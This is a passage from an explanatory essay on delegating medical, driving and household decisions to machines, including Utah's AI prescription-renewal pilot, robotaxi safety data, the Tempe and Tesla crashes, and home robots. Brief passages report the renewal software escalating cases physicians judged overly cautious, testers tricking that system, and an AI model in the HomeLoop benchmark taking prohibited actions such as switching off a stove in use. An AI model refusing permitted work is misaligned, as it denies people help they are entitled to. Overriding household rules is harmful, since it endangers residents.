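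The step from phase one to phase two matters most because the software then decides without a physician in the loop. Later review can reveal a pattern of mistakes, but by then a patient may have been taking the wrong drug for days.

The phases also include too few patients to detect rare harms reliably. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 250 patients, that is 1.2%, or one patient in 83. For all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it is about one in 400, and a harm at that rate would still affect many people if the service spread to other states.

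### Who pays for a mistake?

Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for running and monitoring the software, and patients keep any legal remedy they have against the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the state's AI office and the state's licensing division that arise from the pilot. In return, the division will not penalise the company for unlicensed practice or discipline a physician who only lends their name to a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient.

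Doctronic's own terms of service were much less generous to patients. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that users had a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed in a May 2026 memo deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Jaiswal and colleagues' August article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, still describes terms that cap damages and require each patient to go to arbitration alone. The company carries malpractice insurance, so there should be money to pay a claim, but few patients are likely to pursue one on those terms.

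### The first results

In May, Utah published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The software escalated the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and called the rest overly cautious.

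For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals and escalated the other 280. The first physician accepted about 655 of the recommended renewals and questioned 65. The second accepted about 43 of those 65, and neither physician accepted the remaining 22 or so. About 87 of the escalated cases could have gone ahead.

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor. Only the renewals that the first physician questioned got a second opinion, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. A second reader of the 655 accepted renewals would presumably have questioned a few.

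A more serious problem is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the software and the physician will both miss it, and the case will count as agreement. Physicians may also defer to a recommendation already on the screen, a tendency known as automation bias. Even without these problems, agreement wouldn't show whether the renewals were safe, because that depends on what happened to the patients afterwards.

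About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found ways to trick the system, but the office thought the safeguards protected ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

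Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. I would want to see a lot more data before it did that. As with the refused tablet, a well-designed system should escalate quite a few cases that turn out to be fine, because a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

The pilot looks smaller in newer data that Doctronic reported to the state, which the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, there were 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. This share is hard to compare with the 72%, because a failed identity check or an unlisted drug may have ended some requests before the software could recommend anything. In 13 of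 the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but with fewer than 600 completed renewals, a harm that affects one patient in 200 could have gone unseen. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued on medical grounds that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise people may stay on outdated or unsuitable drugs for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

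The state refused the next day. Officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was checking every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to review the data with them, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group. Physician review is a good answer for phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what comes after phase one.

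In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety, and argued that rates of agreement with physicians cannot supply this evidence by themselves. It wanted evaluators to look for clinically important problems that the software misses, wrong approvals and refusals, and worse results among disadvantaged groups. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), arguing that clinical AI should need something like a doctor's licence, with common standards to meet before deployment. Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a company study that did not test renewals. In 500 telehealth consultations, the software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases.

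The state's best reply, in its May memo, compares the software with ordinary practice rather than with an ideal doctor. Busy clinics often renew prescriptions from a queue without looking closely at recent test results. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring full medical records would exclude many of the people the service could help most. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

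The comparison is partly fair, and the memo acknowledges where it fails. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, while old test results matter most in long-term illness. The office also relied on the drug list excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

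The memo's proposals for particular drugs are more convincing. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned procedures, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at around day 90. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and by July the state had removed a drug of that kind. These rules take away the software's discretion where a mistake would be worst, but not for allergy tablets.

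Automated prescription renewals could also lead patients to miss check-ups, a less obvious risk on which neither side has much evidence yet. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in. Without that visit, a new lump could go unnoticed even if the renewal itself was correct.

In October 2026 Utah expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators. According to *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026),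 an AI may now issue *initial* prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. This delegates considerably more than a renewal does, because with a renewal a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

### Three other delegations

Machines have made some medical decisions for years, and the arrangements differ a great deal.

| Task | What people fix | What the machine decides | Who can intervene |
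|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | The target range, the limits on doses and the user's personal settings | How much insulin to give, every few minutes | The user, who can add a dose, pause the pump or turn the automation off |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Which patients to test and how much disease counts as a positive result | Whether the photographs show that much disease | An eye specialist, but only for patients whom the software refers |
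| Experimental robotic surgery | The operation and the steps it consists of | How to move, grip, clip and cut at each step | A person watching, who can correct or stop the robot |

**Insulin.** People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to take it. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, and too much can make them lose consciousness. In a system called Control-IQ, a sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading to an insulin pump every five minutes. The pump predicts glucose half an hour ahead, adjusts the insulin to match, and stops delivery if it predicts a dangerous low. The user still enters meals.

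Brown and colleagues (2019) tested this system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 112 people to it and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Users of the automated system went from spending 61% of their time in the target glucose range to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, because the tubing that delivers the insulin failed.

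The bionic pancreas leaves more decisions to the machine. Users enter their body weight once, then describe each meal only as usual, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022) compared 219 users with 107 people on standard care. Users' average blood glucose improved, and they again spent about 11 percentage points more time in range. They had more severe lows, at 17.7 per 100 person-years against 10.8, although that difference could be due to chance. Delegating more therefore saved users work without obviously worsening their glucose control, but the trial was too small to establish whether it was equally safe.

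Insulin dosing is easier to delegate safely than prescription renewal, even though insulin is more dangerous than most drugs on Doctronic's list. Each automatic dose is small, and the sensor soon shows whether it was wrong, so the pump can correct many of its own mistakes. Doctronic's software gets no such feedback in the 90 days after it renews a prescription.

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal photographs taken in an ordinary clinic for this damage, without a clinician interpreting the images. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to a specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in a year.

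In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the program on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 whose results they could analyse, the program detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the program, so he had an interest in the result. But an outside reading centre made the diagnoses against which the program was checked, using better images than the program had. This makes the trial far stronger evidence than Doctronic's evaluation, in which reviewers had only the information the software had.

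Suppose that 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have the disease. The program will refer about 87 of them along with 84 healthy people, and it will miss 13. A specialist will correct the 84 false alarms, but nobody will examine the 13 missed patients until their next test unless they notice symptoms.

Those misses have to be weighed against the cases the test finds in people who would otherwise not be tested. In a trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, all the young people offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. At those rates, the AI test would find far more cases than referral, even if it missed one in eight.

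**Surgery.** Few surgical robots decide much. *Medical robotics—Regulatory, ethical, and legal considerations for increasing levels of autonomy* (Yang et al., 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements, and at level 1 it assists, for instance by steadying a tool. At level 2 it performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches. At level 3 it proposes a plan for the surgeon to choose or approve, at level 4 it makes medical decisions under supervision, and at level 5 it needs no surgeon. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee et al., 2024) applied this scale to 49 robots cleared in the United States and placed 86% at level 1 and only 6% at level 3, the highest level any of them reached.

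Experiments have gone further. In 2022 Saeidi and colleagues had a robot stitch together the cut ends of the small intestine in four living pigs, while a person supervised and approved its plans (*Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*). In July 2025 Kim and colleagues reported a robot that had learned from demonstrations to do part of a gallbladder removal (*SRT-H: A hierarchical framework for autonomous surgery via language-conditioned imitation learning*). One part of its software chooses the next step and expresses it in words, and another turns the words into movement, so a person can correct the robot by talking to it. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery on eight pig gallbladders, a sequence of 17 tasks, without help or failure.

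This was impressive, but the organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, which no hospital would accept.

### What does the patient agree to?

In medicine, "autonomy" usually means the patient's right to decide what happens to their own body. Delegating decisions to a machine can support that right. Someone whose pump adjusts their insulin overnight can sleep without an alarm, and someone in rural Utah may be able to keep taking a drug they would otherwise run out of.

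Consent works differently, though, when a machine makes many decisions. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, and nobody could consent to each one. The user consents instead to the method the pump uses to set doses. That seems acceptable because they can watch the results and switch the automation off, so leaving it on effectively renews their consent continually.

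Doctronic's patients consent to something closer to a single decision. Before the chatbot discusses a renewal, it must tell them that they are using generative AI, who runs it, how it will use their data and how to complain, and they must acknowledge this. It does not have to tell them whether a physician will check the renewal before it goes out, how often physicians have disagreed with the software, or which medical records it cannot see. A patient deciding whether to trust it would probably find those facts more useful than the company's contact details.

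Informed consent also normally covers the alternatives. A doctor might mention a newer drug with fewer side effects, or ask whether the patient still wants treatment. The software is not allowed to change the treatment, so unless it escalates the case, the patient in effect chooses between the old prescription and none. McDougall (2019) raises a related concern in *Computer knows best? The need for value-flexibility in medical AI*. Ranking treatments by how long patients survive puts survival first, although some patients would rather have a shorter life with less pain. McDougall wants such systems to take account of the individual patient's values. Control-IQ also has a built-in everyday target, which users cannot replace with their own, although they can switch to sleep and exercise settings.

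In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to refuse AI involvement in both. Utah's agreement gives patients a similar right, since they can ask for a human physician at any stage. Its value depends on how quickly a physician is available. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an ordinary appointment, so a person with three tablets left may accept the software's decision only because they can't wait.

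A patient under anaesthetic cannot refuse anything, so if a robot ever performs part of an operation on its own, the patient will have to agree beforehand to which decisions the robot may make and who will be standing by to stop it.

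## How much of driving has been delegated, and how safely?

Waymo, Google's sister company, makes more than half a million trips a week on US city streets with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Darius Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Many more people own cars that steer and brake for themselves while the driver watches the road. Engineers and regulators describe both using the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published in 2014. The usual objections to levels of automation apply here too, but much of the law and most of the crash data depend on the SAE levels.

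### The SAE levels

A driving system's level of automation depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and under what conditions the system may drive.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Where the system may drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Nowhere |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
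| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

A level describes how the manufacturer intends to divide the driving between person and system, and doesn't reliably indicate how well the system drives. Tesla's FSD Supervised can handle most kinds of road, but it is level 2 because the driver must keep watching. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked in the United States only in highway traffic jams, at up to 40 mph, yet it was level 3 because the driver could look away. Mercedes removed it in January 2026 in favour of a forthcoming level 2 system.

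The step from level 2 to level 3 takes responsibility as well as work away from the driver. Suppose a car fails to detect a stopped lorry. At level 2 the driver has failed too, because looking out for lorries is still their job. At level 3 the manufacturer has told the driver that they may read their messages until the system prompts them to take over, so it would be unfair to blame them for not seeing the lorry. This shift in responsibility is probably one reason some manufacturers keep very capable systems at level 2. The SAE standard does not settle legal liability, so each country has to decide it.

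### Where a car may drive, and how it stops

The "limited conditions" in the table are the system's *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day its designers built it for. Waymo's domain consists of mapped areas of particular cities. Two level 4 vehicles can have very different domains. One may be a shuttle that follows a single quiet lane at walking pace, and the other a robotaxi in San Francisco.

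When a trip cannot safely continue, the vehicle should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which a crash is less likely. This usually means stopping, preferably out of traffic. A level 4 system must be able to do this without help, so nobody needs to sit behind the wheel.

An automated car can cause harm while trying to stop safely. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled towards the kerb to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists this crash and Uber's in Tempe, Arizona, as two that were enough to shut down whole driverless programmes.

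A car also has to recognise when its surroundings have changed. A freeway that is inside the domain in the morning can be effectively outside it by noon if a crew has closed two lanes with cones. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into work zones. It issued a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

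In response, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard and barred them from every freeway in the state. The order will last until the company can show that its cars detect and respond properly to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said that the incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets. The second set of failures is more worrying than the first because Waymo had already identified the problem and believed it was fixed.

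Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped buses, five of them after the company said it had updated the software. Waymo recalled the software that December. A human driver who gets a ticket for passing a bus will usually be more careful next time, but only that driver learns from it. A software fault can be present in every car at once, but a repair that works can also fix it in all of them.

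Teoh and colleagues also mention a federal investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That may be true of a driver who was also going 17 mph, but a careful driver might have been going slower near a school.

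### What robotaxis decide alone

The passenger chooses the destination, and the car makes nearly every other decision, including the route, the lane, the speed, when to give way and where to pull over. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five markets. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) compares this with the whole area Tesla's robotaxis cover in Houston. Waymo also plans to launch in Germany, where it is starting with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

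People still help driverless cars from a distance. Waymo says on its safety website that a car can contact a human agent for more information when it meets something unusual. If a lorry is blocking a street, for example, the agent might tell the car whether the street is closed or suggest a way round, while the car continues to do the driving. This is called *remote assistance*. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes through a video link. The federal crash database puts both in one category, so researchers cannot tell from it how often a person was driving remotely.

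Early in 2026 Waymo told US senators that it had about 70 human agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. With more than 40 cars per agent, the agents cannot watch every journey, so for most of a trip no human oversees the car. An agent gets involved when the car sends a question. This is efficient, but an agent cannot correct a mistake that the car has not detected.

Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm. The requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

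### Do driverless cars crash less often?

The most useful independent comparison with human drivers comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They used the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Until June 2025, when the agency set minimum amounts of property damage for reporting, companies had to report even trivial bumps, whereas human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

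One study compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The comparison covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a driver and 222 billion miles driven by people.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
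|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would probably report | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| Hits the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

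The first three results are strong, but the cyclist result is almost uninformative because it rests on three crashes. The severity of any injury was unknown in seven other Waymo crashes, but even if all seven hurt someone, Waymo's rate would be about 72% below the human rate.

Waymo's own, newer figures cover 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than its human benchmark, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few events, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99% fewer, assuming the benchmark is right. An earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It covered 56.7 million miles and also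 found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments.

### How much should one trust the comparison?

For years nearly all the evidence came from Waymo. Even a defender interviewed for *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* (The Argument) agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but pointed out that nobody else had done it. The IIHS study largely resolves this problem, although it still depends on Waymo's published mileage and the companies' own crash descriptions.

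Those descriptions are incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify reports from every US operator. A separate data field named a police agency in 512 crashes. In 237 of these, the description didn't mention the police and the model classed the crash as too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues read the reports themselves but faced the same omissions. The police had been involved in 16% of the incidents they classed as not reportable. If 16% of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they discarded had counted, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

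The choice of human baseline matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure has neither adjustment and covers a wider urban area. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below the first baseline but only about 47% below the second. Both reductions are large, but the 90% figure should be quoted with its baseline.

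San Francisco also had the weakest result among the IIHS study's three larger samples, with Waymo having 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this could reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes.

Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison. Jang found injuries in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that its airbags deploy whether or not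 anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% as well. This is a good reply, because having nobody inside does not prevent a collision. But empty cars add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that enough extra traffic could cancel the benefit.

Streetsblog USA also objects that human driving is far too low a standard. The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used a stricter standard, comparing Waymo's cars with recent models driven by humans. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims. This comparison still includes drunk drivers, but a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis has good reason to compare them with the drivers already on its roads.

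Deaths are harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average US driver. By the same reasoning, it would need roughly two years with ten times as many rides. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths.

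None of these comparisons covers freeways, so they provide no evidence about the driving that California has just banned. They also apply only to Waymo. Its competitors publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for judging companies' safety claims. Jang avoids the need for mileage by studying what kinds of crashes driverless cars have. Relatively few involve a single vehicle or a turn across oncoming traffic, but this does not show how often the cars crash. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of "driverless", this evidence is also almost entirely about Waymo, which had all but one of the 456 crashes.

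Waymo's cars are therefore very probably safer than the average human driver on the surface streets where they operate. How much safer they are is less certain, and another company's robotaxi could be much better or much worse.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

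The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternated between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

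The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms. When the delay ended, it was too late to avoid the pedestrian. In that situation the car was designed only to sound a warning and slow gently, and it hit her at about 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active, it prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the car's speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

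Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures to keep them alert, all of which they traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it seldom checked the video recordings of its operators. The other factors the investigators listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

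The one-second delay makes sense only if someone is watching the road and can brake during it. Uber's engineers had made the car depend on the operator's attention, which its managers had made less reliable. Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

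### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Uber's car was a prototype with a paid operator, whereas George McGee was driving his own Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. He had Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

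McGee settled with the victims. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers turn it on elsewhere, and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. McGee testified that he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed only McGee, who had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. It maintained that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

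On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, for a total of $243 million. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. It also asked for a new trial or a judgment in its favour, which Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026.

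McGee's duty to watch the road did not protect Tesla, because a jury could still decide that the company should have expected drivers to neglect that duty. The operational design domain was central to the argument, since Autopilot's manual described where drivers should use the system but the software did not stop them from using it elsewhere. A Waymo, by contrast, does not take trips outside its service area. The verdict does not bind other courts, and a jury that gave more weight to the fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator might have decided differently. But the verdict gives manufacturers a financial reason to design cars that enforce the limits of their domain.

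### Who counts as the driver?

Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver who must obey signals, stay sober and stop after a crash. Legislators have reassigned these duties in different ways.

| Law | Person at the wheel while the car drives itself | Car with nobody at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives | A licensed operator oversees the journey, and an authorised company answers for how the car drives |
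| Germany, Road Traffic Act as amended in 2017 and 2021 | Still the driver, but may turn their attention away | A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the system off, and the vehicle's keeper has duties of maintenance and oversight |
| California | The operator | The operator is whoever causes the technology to engage |
| Texas, under a 2017 law | The owner of the driving system counts as the operator for traffic offences | The same |

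The British Act most clearly shifts responsibility for driving from the person in the car to a company. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company, usually the manufacturer, must take responsibility for how it behaves. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver used in the American crash comparisons. The user-in-charge keeps duties other than driving, such as having insurance, and must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". The government plans to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

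German law gives the person at the wheel more responsibility than British law does. They must take over when the system prompts them or when it is obvious that it can no longer handle the driving. If a tyre burst and the car gave no prompt, a German driver who noticed the bang and carried on reading could be at fault. A British user-in-charge would generally be immune until the car prompted them to take over. The British rule is easier to follow, but it depends more on the car detecting its own problems. In both countries, an injured person can usually claim from an insurer without first proving who made the mistake.

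In the United States, federal regulators oversee vehicles through safety standards, crash reports and recalls, while the states have traditionally decided who may drive. This division can be awkward to apply to a car with no driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice is not an ordinary fine, but it gives the Department of Motor Vehicles a record of violations to use when it reviews the company's permit.

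These differences largely disappear at level 2, because all of these jurisdictions treat the person at the wheel as the driver. Someone whose Tesla has driven them to work for a year without a mistake has the same legal duty to watch the road as on the first day.

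## What can be delegated to machines in the home?

No one has to supervise a household robot the way a driver must watch the road. Its owner may be out while it works around a toddler, a visiting plumber and a grandmother who is unsteady on her feet. None of them agreed to delegate decisions to the robot, and the toddler is too young to agree.

Homes also lack the common layout that signs and lane markings give to streets. *HomeLoop* (2026) simulates homes in which an AI model directs a robot and the household's connected devices. Google's Gemma model attempted 174 combinations of home and task in ten unfamiliar homes. It succeeded in 42% of them, compared with 60% for the same tasks in the main test house. A scripted program could do all 174. In the new homes, Gemma also did things the test prohibited, which it had never done in the main house. In seven of the eight homes that included a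 cooking task, it switched off the stove while the resident was using it.

Household jobs also take more steps than they seem to. The requests that *PAIR* (2026) collected from people needed 9.9 subtasks on average. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a ten-step job about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, it will finish about 35% of the time. The six robot-control models in *PAIR* completed none of 120 test runs.

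### The vacuum and the ladybird

Robot vacuums avoid most of these difficulties because they do one fixed job. The user chooses when and roughly where to clean, and the machine works out its path.

Even vacuuming involves a value choice. Misselhorn asks whether a robot vacuum that meets a ladybird should suck it up, steer around it or chase it away, and whether it should treat a spider the same way. An ordinary Roomba can't make that decision, so its designers have in effect made it by building a machine that vacuums up whatever fits. The householder might have wanted to save the ladybird but not the spider.

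A setting for insects would return the choice to the householder, but the vacuum would probably need a camera to tell a ladybird from a crumb. In 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that contract workers who labelled images from development versions of a Roomba had posted some of them in private Facebook groups. One showed a woman on a toilet and another a child lying in a hallway. The manufacturer said that the testers had agreed in writing to the recording. Such an agreement may be enough for the tester, but it gives much weaker protection to a child or guest who walks past.

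### What home humanoids do unaided

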